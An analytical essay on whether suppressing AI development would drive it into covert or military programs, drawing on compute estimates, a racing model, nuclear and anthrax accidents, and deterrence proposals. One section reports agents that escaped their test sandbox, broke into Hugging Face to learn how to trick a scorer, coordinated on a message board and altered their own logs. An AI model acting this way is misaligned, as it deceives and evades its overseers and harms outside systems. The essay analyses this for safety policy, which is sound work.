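Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 32 in about 40 months, so a hidden program with one-thirtieth of the leader's chips could by then match the effective compute the leader had at the start.

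The eight-month rate came from the whole field, which had far more chips and researchers than any hidden program and published much of its work. It therefore supports the idea of a fast hidden program only if open research continues. In a story by a member of the AI Futures Project, a lone covert program improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 in ten years. That is one halving every one and a half to three years, roughly two to four times slower than the whole field.

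The rate of software progress may also have changed since 2023, because developers now get many of their gains from different kinds of training. The AI Futures Project says it is uncertain about the effect of cutting compute mostly because it is unsure how fast software is currently improving. Faster software progress would help a hidden program more if its rivals published their work, because otherwise the program would gain only from its own discoveries.

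A hidden program can use openly released weights instead of paying to develop a comparable model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. A covert program that started then could have downloaded, for free, a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Suppression that stops new releases keeps this starting point from improving, but models that people have already downloaded remain available.

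The AI 2040 plan bans further advanced open-weight models, but the project told a critic that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban. That fits its view that chips determine how fast a program can advance. A more direct danger is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A covert program could distill the legal models without stealing any weights, and the project says it wants better ways to limit how much such a program could gain.

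The plan also tries to prevent hidden developers from using legal AI systems as researchers. The publicly available models are supposed to be bad at AI research, and monitors would check what customers ask them to do. One skeptic told the scenario's author that nobody could control millions of expert-level AI systems for years, whatever the rules. If he is right, the legal AI systems would be more dangerous than the hidden program.

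### Training across distant sites

A hidden program would probably have to divide its chips among many small sites, with connections too slow for ordinary training. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site take many training steps before the sites exchange results.

Clark, in *Import AI 398*, a February 2025 issue of his newsletter on AI research, described an improved version called Streaming DiLoCo. It makes three changes:

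1. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which spreads out the traffic.
2. They continue training during the exchange instead of waiting for it to finish.
3. They send numbers in 4 bits instead of 32, which cuts the amount of data by a factor of eight.

Together these changes cut the required connection speed by a factor of about 100, with little loss in quality. Clark concluded that distributed training undermines policies that rely on monitoring large data centers, because loosely connected groups of computers might build powerful systems together.

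DeepMind's researchers trained models with between 35 million and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and only simulated the method's efficiency at 100 billion. The company Prime Intellect had used an open version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion. Leading models are much larger, so these results are weak evidence that thirty secret sites could train one together. Even if they could, the method would only help a program stay hidden and use the chips it already had. It would not add compute, so the 14-year figure would not get shorter.

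### What Chinese developers have done with fewer chips

Chinese companies have come close to the leading American developers despite American export controls that restricted their supply of chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Clark reported that it scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition exam, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. Kimi k1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 77.5 percent. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model from which it developed R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, though this figure excludes earlier experiments.

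Clark thought the competition was unusually close because reasoning models were new, but he still expected Western laboratories' extra compute to matter. Later estimates support him to some degree. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated in May of that year that Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones. In July 2026, a critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario put the gap at perhaps eight months. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the gap has grown, but they give little sign that it has closed.

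Developers in China have also worked on getting more from domestic chips. Import AI reported tests of how well AI models could improve software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Clark considered such software essential for China to improve the efficiency of its own hardware rapidly. A covert program would probably have to use the Chinese model, because Anthropic and OpenAI could see what it asked their models to do.

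A hidden program with few chips would advance more slowly than the eight-month gap between Chinese and American developers suggests. At the end of 2025, China's share of the world's compute was roughly 36 times that of the scenario's covert program. Chinese companies could also read American papers and learn from American models. A follower can stay a few months behind because others test which ideas work. If a suppressor destroys the leaders, a hidden program has to make those discoveries itself.

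### Taking the lead without growing

Suppose a series of strikes cuts the open developers' compute by 99 percent, from 200 million H100-equivalents to 2 million, and misses the hidden program entirely. The hidden program still has 500,000, so it has gone from 1/400 of the open developers' compute to a quarter without adding any chips. If it used all its chips for research and the open developers still used only half of theirs, it would have half as much research compute as all of them together.

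The project's slowdown estimate can be used to convert these amounts of compute into time. A leading company with 30 times the hidden program's compute has 15 million H100-equivalents before the strikes. The table shows how long each program would then take to do what that company would have done in one year. It assumes that they all start with equally good models, use all the listed chips for research and learn nothing from each other.

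| Program | H100-equivalents | Years needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open company before the strikes | 15 million | 1 | – |
| Hidden program, before and after | 500,000 | 14 | 6–22 |
| Same open company, left with 1% of its chips | 150,000 | 36 | 12–64 |
| All surviving open compute in one project | 2 million | 5 | 3–6 |

The hidden program takes the lead if the surviving companies stay separate, because it has more than three times as much compute as the largest of them. If a government combines the companies' chips in one open project, that project stays well ahead. The outcome depends on what the surviving companies do as well as on how many chips the suppressor misses.

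The hidden program needs 14 years in either case. Without the strikes, the leading company would have reached the same point in one year. The strikes could therefore put a hidden program in the lead, as supporters of the displacement claim argue, and still delay dangerous AI by more than a decade, as opponents argue. Someone who thinks the hidden program is far more likely to cause a disaster might still oppose the strikes, but would have to explain why 13 extra years of safety work would not make up for the added risk.

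The delay is shorter if the suppressor acts late. If the leading company was only three months from its goal and the hidden program had an equally good model, the same slowdown would leave the hidden program needing about three and a half years to reach that goal. Members of the AI Futures Project consider covert programs much more worrying if an agreement starts after an intelligence explosion is well under way. Copied weights are most valuable then, because they could give a hidden program automated researchers that it could not have trained itself.

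The hidden program's large relative gain would also be brief if the chip factories survived. In the scenario, the world's stock slightly more than doubles each year, so by 2029 the factories would be producing about 100 million H100-equivalents a year. Six months of production would raise the open stock from 2 million to about 52 million, and the hidden program would again have only about 1/100 as much compute as everyone else. Rebuilding data centers would take longer than making chips, but a strike on data centers alone would not keep the hidden program near the lead for many years.

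### When the chip supply is gone

One participant in the discussion of the AI 2040 scenario proposed that the United States and China jointly destroy much of their chip stock, the factories, and the machines that make the most advanced chips. He estimated that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train leading AI systems again. Another participant, who favored strict limits on the chip supply without destroying it, thought that such limits alone could in many cases cause a delay of 15 to 30 years.

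A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that dismantling the chip supply might work as well as the project's plan or better, but saw a problem with covert programs. A hidden program with 100,000 chips gives little geopolitical advantage while everyone else has hundreds of millions, but it might give more once the supply is gone. In his example, the covert program spends the 2030s improving its algorithms and by 2040 is only a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. He said the outcome of such a race was not obvious.

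His example is near the fast end of the project's range. A program with 100,000 chips has 1/150 as much compute as the leading company in the table, which has 15 million. If the slowdown estimate extends that far, the program would need about 49 years to do one year of the leader's work, or 15 years at the low end. The estimate describes an intelligence explosion and may not apply to the slower research before it. But it suggests that a small hidden program would need a lot of luck with algorithms to finish before the rest of the world had rebuilt its chip industry.

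The rebuilding might also go faster than the proposal assumes. Chip makers print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A reader commenting on the scenario cited a Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype in 2025. The prototype had not yet made working chips, and the government wanted it to do so by 2028. The state-backed effort began around 2019. On that schedule, this one part of the supply chain would take nearly a decade, and a country starting after a worldwide dismantling could buy fewer of the other parts abroad.

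The person who proposed dismantling the chip supply was less worried about covert programs. He thought espionage was more than 70 percent likely to expose one, and that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip factories would bomb the program. He also argued that a hidden AI would have fewer resources to take over than in the AI 2040 scenario, where a secretly built superintelligence could try to seize huge data centers and a large robot industry. Without these, it would have to build its own robots and chips, and outsiders would probably notice.

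If an agreement restricted the use of AI chips without destroying them, and inspectors found a dangerous covert program, the open developers could put their data centers back to work on research and quickly outpace it. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls such idle capacity "dry tinder", because companies could redirect it just as quickly if the agreement collapsed. Destroying the chips, for instance by bombing data centers, would remove the danger of a sudden open race, but also the option of racing to overtake a hidden program.

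## Whether hidden and military programs take less care

A ten-year delay is worth less if the program that finishes after it is reckless. The third link of the displacement claim is that hidden programs take less care than the open ones they replace. There are several reasons to expect this, but secrecy also frees developers from some of the pressures that make open laboratories hurry. Past secret work includes both terrible accidents and an excellent safety record.

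### What secrecy does to caution

A public laboratory can give its model to outside testers, who may notice faults that the staff have missed or stopped worrying about. It can also publish its methods for other researchers to check. A hidden program can do neither without revealing itself. Its staff can run the same tests, but they would be judging their own work.

Staff of a hidden program would also find it harder to object. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly supported Coxon but thought the company was trying its best. In a covert program, a post like Coxon's would expose the project, and its author would probably go to prison.

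Workers on secret projects usually learn only what their jobs require, so the people closest to a danger may not know about it. During the Second World War, the US Army did not tell most workers at Oak Ridge, where factories enriched uranium, what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, found workers handling uranium solutions in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The Army agreed to explain the danger only after Feynman said that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety.

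Rulers may also choose staff for loyalty, or keep them loyal through fear. Stalin put the head of his secret police in charge of the Soviet bomb project, and Saddam Hussein's chief nuclear physicist came to the job from detention. Staff managed this way have good reason not to report a problem that would delay the work.

Caution also delays a small program more than a large one. Suppose a developer sets aside a fifth of its compute for safety testing. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how progress slows as compute shrinks, the rest of its work takes about 19 percent longer. That adds about ten weeks for an open company with a year of work left, and 2.7 years for a hidden program that needs 14 years to do the same work. Somebody might discover the hidden program during those extra years.

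Other effects of secrecy favor caution. A hidden program has no customers to please or product launches to rush. It also has a reason to keep its AI under tight control, because an agent that escaped onto the internet could expose the program. It will probably give fewer people access to its model weights. A developer that went into hiding would gain some motives for care and lose others, and a formal model helps to show which matter most.

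### A model of racing developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
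3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to a rival by s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the cost when

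s = μ / (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), so weak teams take the least care. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team's safety is its lead over the second-strongest team, divided by e. Neither value can exceed 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

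| Field | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A strike that reduces five teams to two makes the survivors more careful if their enmity stays the same, which counts against the displacement claim. But if the strike also doubles their enmity, most of the benefit disappears, and in the last column almost all of it does. Critch's warning about frightened rivals therefore matters most when the survivors hate the attacker or each other.

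Hiding moves the field from the last column toward the middle one, and its effect depends on enmity and how much skill matters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, hiding raises the risk from 42 to 56 percent. If skill matters more (μ = 2) and enmity is 1, hiding lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent, because a team that can't see a close rival feels less pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing information when skill matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make trust and agreements between teams harder.

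A version of the selection effect also appears in the middle column. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and enmity is 1. They choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.1. Normally the stronger team wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a strike destroys the stronger team after both have chosen, the weaker team wins, with a 90 percent chance of disaster. The weaker team would have no reason to rush if it knew it was alone, but when programs are hidden it might never find out.

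### Adding the fear of discovery

The model leaves out efforts to suppress AI development, but a simple calculation can include them. Suppose a hidden program could launch its AI now with a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or spend 2.7 more years on safety. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent a year, the program has a 75 percent chance of lasting that long. If its leaders think losing the program would be as bad as a disaster, waiting is worthwhile only if the extra work raises the chance of avoiding disaster to more than about two-thirds. If the chance of discovery is 30 percent a year, the program has only a 38 percent chance of lasting, and waiting would not be worthwhile even if the extra work removed all risk of disaster.

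A government that expects an AI disaster to kill its own people should consider losing its program less bad than such a disaster. If it considers discovery halfway between success and disaster, any improvement in safety is worth waiting for, at either rate of discovery. Fear of discovery therefore makes leaders reckless mainly when they expect to lose nearly everything if the program is found. A suppressor who threatens to overthrow them is more likely to make them reckless than one who threatens only their data centers.

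All of this assumes that teams understand the danger and weigh it sensibly. A team that does not believe in the danger will take few precautions, whether hidden or open. Past secret programs are better evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure.

### The Kyshtym explosion

Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and after 1949 Moscow demanded more bombs in less time. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War*, attributes radiation overdoses in 17,245 workers between 1948 and 1958 to a disregard for basic safety standards. According to a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, construction was poor and prisoners did much of the work, including highly technical procedures.

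Mayak also dumped liquid waste in the Techa River, which supplied water to the villages downstream. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* that this waste released about 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity between 1949 and 1959 and exposed more than 30,000 people. This routine dumping released about a third more radioactivity than the plant's most famous accident, which spread 74 petabecquerels beyond its fence.

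That accident happened on 29 September 1957, after the cooling system for a tank of radioactive waste failed and nobody noticed. The water boiled away, the waste heated to about 350 degrees Celsius, and the tank exploded, throwing off its 160-ton concrete lid. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the plant. The rest drifted over a region where about 270,000 people lived.

Officials moved 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within two weeks. They waited about eight months to move another 2,280 and up to 22 months to move 8,300 more. They did not explain why. Police guarded a closed zone, but local people kept using parts of it because they had no clean pasture and no official information about the contamination.

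The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years later. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official reason for the silence was that Mayak was a military plant. The government claimed that nobody had died, but Soviet sources quoted in a CIA file spoke of hundreds of deaths. Later research on about 21,400 exposed people found a higher risk of cancer.

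The CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 but did not publish what it knew. Rabl thinks the agency wanted to protect the new nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. Someone who detects an accident in a rival's covert AI program might keep quiet for similar reasons, or to avoid revealing how they found out.

In December 1949, Hanford staff deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and the public learned of it only in 1986.

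Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers at Windscale in Britain discovered a fire in a reactor that was making plutonium for the country's bombs. As at Kyshtym, the plant was under pressure to produce more material, and its designers had underestimated the danger. But the public knew of the fire within days, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. The government published a summary of its inquiry that November, though it withheld the full report for 30 years. Military urgency probably contributed to both accidents. Soviet secrecy had its clearest effect afterwards, on the people who went on living with the contamination.

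Outsiders can now detect a radioactive release even if the country responsible denies it. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and weather models traced it to the southern Urals. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* recounts that Russian authorities repeatedly denied that the Mayak nuclear facility was involved. An AI system that deceives its developers inside a sealed data center leaves no comparable physical trace for outsiders to detect.

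### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April and May 1979, people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, but American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Compound 19 was separate from Biopreparat, which was supposedly civilian.

In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and argued in detail that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Several scientists who later investigated the outbreak in Sverdlovsk found this explanation plausible at the time. Even experts can reach the wrong conclusion if they see only what the responsible government shows them.

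Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traced the outbreak to its source by comparing where victims had been with weather data. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, the researchers, who arrived in 1992, used gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a government list of people whose families were due compensation. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

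Meselson and colleagues worked out where 66 of the 77 victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a strip about four kilometers long that ran south from Compound 19, and another three lived there. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes that began near Compound 19 on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The researchers concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the compound on 2 April, and that the release could have weighed from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

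Investigators could not establish why the spores escaped. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, did not replace it, and ran the machines for several hours. Alibek, the former Biopreparat manager, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten the filter and soon noticed their mistake. He thought the deaths could have reached hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown toward the city. That seems too high, because 1 to 2 percent of workers at a factory downwind fell ill, and the same rate across the city would have meant at most 24,000 cases.

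Staff at open laboratories forget filters too. But if Alibek is right that the staff soon noticed, they could have warned the city's doctors within a day. The doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release, by which time at least 14 people had died. Antibiotics can protect people who have inhaled spores but are not yet ill, and victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after exposure, so an early warning would probably have saved many of them.

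The later response helped protect people but also disguised the leak. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible for a vaccine received at least one dose. Posters and newspapers carried warnings against uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at roadblocks. In May 1992, 13 years after the leak, President Yeltsin became the first Soviet or Russian leader to publicly blame the military.

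### Secret programs that were careful or slow

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is the best evidence that military secrecy does not have to make people careless. Its reactor designs have been secret since the 1950s. The Navy says it has operated the reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s but blamed neither loss on a reactor accident.

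The Soviet navy was just as secretive, and reactor accidents on its submarines killed eight men in 1961, nine in 1968 and ten in 1985. Secrecy therefore can't explain the difference in safety between the two navies, which were racing each other with similar machines. Management probably explains much of it. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American program for more than thirty years, interviewed its officers himself and insisted on strict training. He also held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and regularly testified to Congress. Outside reviewers with security clearances examined his reactor designs.

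The American reactor program was therefore secret but not covert. Its existence was public, Congress funded it, and people outside the Navy could refuse to approve a design. A hidden AI program might have a leader as strict as Rickover, but it would lack outside reviewers and a legislature that controlled its funding.

Some covert programs were also cautious. South Africa stored each of its nuclear bombs in two parts in separate vaults, and its engineers spent years making the design safe and reliable. Iraq's covert program was mostly inefficient, and it hurt few people because it produced so little.

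These cases suggest that covert programs vary a lot in how careful they are. The Mayak and Soviet submarine programs were under constant pressure to match a rival. South Africa had only a few bombs to make and no competitor, and in the race model a team without a competitor can take precautions without losing the race. A covert AI program that expects a strike or a rival's success at any time would be closer to Mayak's position.

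### What happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Publicly known developers can also be careless. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model available only inside the company and running with reduced safeguards. So even a publicly known developer can do its most dangerous work out of public view.

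Outsiders noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

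OpenAI then came under pressure to explain. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions and that the company had promised a technical report. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and written reasoning.

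This outside work changed the explanation for the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the usual account that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents altered the logs of their own actions. A developer that believed the first explanation might have hidden the answers better without addressing the agents' habit of deceiving the scorer.

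OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, so the next one could receive less scrutiny.

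| Accident | When the operator's government or company admitted it | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Nearly 32 years later | Exiles and foreign scientists, without access to the site |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 13 years later | Meselson's team in the city from 1992, without the hospital records |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 days after the attack ended | METR and Redwood within 6 weeks, with about 1,300 transcripts |

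The table compares political systems as well as degrees of secrecy, because the Soviet Union tried to keep its civil accidents quiet too. A company that relies on customers also has more reason to admit an accident than a weapons plant does.

A hidden program would still have some of the checks that worked in July 2026. Its staff could monitor their agents, perhaps better than OpenAI did, and a company that the agents attacked could still notice and call the police. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and the public learned only because OpenAI found the evidence in its own records and disclosed it. A covert program would have strong reasons to keep such evidence secret. Investigators might then blame an ordinary government hacking unit, and nobody outside the program would learn that its AI was out of control.

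Other developers would also lose the warning. METR's first survey of such behavior, in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents at large AI companies acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for the survey. This sharing lets one developer prepare for a fault that another has found. Hidden programs could read the reports but would add nothing to them, so each might discover its own faults only when something went wrong.

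### Proposals for secure government projects

Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the best way to make AI safer is to move it out of private companies and into a guarded government project. Their report draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists in AI, intelligence, law and construction. They say that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that private developers are cutting corners on controlling their systems. One former OpenAI researcher told them he guessed the company would not tighten security because that would slow it down. The race model also predicts this reluctance.

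A government project could well be better at preventing theft, because it could vet its staff, guard its buildings and fund precautions that no customer would pay for. That would stop careless groups from getting a powerful model by copying it. But security against theft does not make a model honest. The Mayak nuclear plant had guards and secrecy, and its operators still did not notice when the cooling of a waste tank failed.

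Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and write that a project must consider how good its control methods are when deciding what to build. They also think the project must balance this against the need for speed, because China is a serious competitor. They want oversight similar to the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

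The proposed project would also suppress AI development elsewhere. One of its main objectives is AI that can deny capabilities to other countries, and it is meant to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. This would reduce the number of competitors and make the remaining ones more hostile. In the race model, merging five American laboratories into one leaves fewer teams, which usually makes everyone safer. The table of disaster risks suggests that much of this gain could disappear if the merged project then attacks its rivals. The attacks would also give those rivals a reason to hide their work.

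The argument for government projects is stronger if they copy the Navy's reactor program closely. The public would know that the project existed, and outside reviewers would have access to its models and the power to stop work. Whistleblowers could go to cleared inspectors or to Congress. Without those arrangements, a government project would be as rushed as a public laboratory and, like a covert program, would escape criticism. Greater secrecy would also make it harder to check that the arrangements were still in place.

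## Ways of suppressing AI that give less reason to hide

Anyone trying to suppress a government's AI program can influence whether the government hides it by changing how attractive the other options are. A surprise strike destroys only the sites the attacker knows about, so the government's best defense against another strike is to make its sites harder to find. The government might choose not to hide the program if declared sites were safe from attack, or if stopping brought a reward.

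Suppose that finishing a powerful AI in secret is worth 1 to a government, stopping is worth C, and discovery costs it L. Let q be the chance that a hidden program finishes, and assume that someone discovers every program that doesn't. Hiding then pays when q − (1 − q) × L is more than C, or

q > (C + L) / (1 + L).

The table uses invented values. L is zero in the first row because a government that expects another strike anyway loses nothing extra by hiding.

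| Terms | Value of stopping (C) | Cost of discovery (L) | Hiding pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike with no offer | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A penalty for hiding | 0 | 0.2 | 17% |
| A reward for stopping | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% |

The AI Futures Project estimated that the covert program in its scenario had a less than 10 percent chance of success. A government that believed this would stop even for the modest reward in the third row. But the calculation leaves out the fear that the other side is hiding a program too, and rewards don't remove that motive.

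### Threatened sabotage between states

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. States would therefore threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects:

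1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI development.
2. It tells them which activities would provoke sabotage. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.
3. If a rival goes ahead, the state begins with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run.
4. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers.
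5. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Under this scheme, the rival can back down at any step. A developer can do ordinary AI work openly and has a reason to hide only the forbidden part, so it gains less from hiding than it would if every data center were a target. However, the forbidden work can run on the same chips as the ordinary work, so a developer could keep its data center in plain view and conceal only what the chips were computing.

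In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the worry about hidden and hardened sites by arguing that leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a developer needs to stay competitive. They say a state that hardened its sites anyway and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger action. They want states to avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation, and to adopt chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections.

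This answer works better for hardening facilities than for hiding them. Satellites can see a tunnel entrance, but a well-hidden program gives nobody any confirmation of its intentions. The paper also compares MAIM with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The campaign delayed the program, but inspectors then lost track of Iran's uranium.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, objected that a state that halts its AI program ends up about as badly off as one whose program is attacked, since it loses the program either way. In the terms of the table, MAIM threatens a penalty but offers no reward for stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a state determined to continue, because the state would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less risky methods. That is a reasonable case for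 delay, but they accept that the state would keep working behind better defenses.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND researcher, Mazarr, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and build up their ability to withstand attacks in case the promise is broken.

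Mazarr asked ChatGPT to summarize his proposal and approved of the result, which warned that threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy". Although he is a critic who wants less confrontation, his own response to the possibility of sabotage includes "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of American AI to make an attack less tempting.

Arms control can work even when countries hide their weapons to protect them. During the Cold War, American and Soviet treaties limited the launch tubes on missile submarines, which each side could count by satellite while the boats were being built or in port. The boats could then hide at sea, and because neither side could destroy them all, neither had much to gain from attacking first. Hiding AI chips is harder to reconcile with an agreement. Inspectors can estimate the size of a program by counting its chips, but an agreement also has to control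 what the chips compute, and with current technology inspectors need physical access to the chips to check this.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspection they can't tell when to carry out the threat. A rival could also approach the red line gradually, since AI systems take over research a little at a time. MIRI recommended drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, and adding rewards and assurances to the threats. Violations of an earlier line would be easier to see, but it would forbid much more, so more developers would want to get around it.

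Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years, long enough for rivals to react, and that threats can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would lead to military retaliation, and no rival has shut the grid down. But a blackout is obvious, and a successful recursion in a guarded building might not be. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proposers acknowledge.

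In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford disputes the parallel between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney thought retaliation would be unreliable and attackers hard to identify, but reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it works even if nobody knows who sabotaged it. But a state that can't tell who is sabotaging its projects has reason to hide them from everyone.

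It is also unclear whether governments would take the threat seriously. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which analyzes whether China would sabotage an American project, gives the first of several premises a probability of about 70 percent and predicts that China's awareness of the stakes will grow. The remaining premises can only lower the overall probability.

### A negotiated halt

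MIRI's researchers later wrote a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines its limits partly in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and the numbers are the researchers' best guesses.

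| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Running existing AI models | Allowed |

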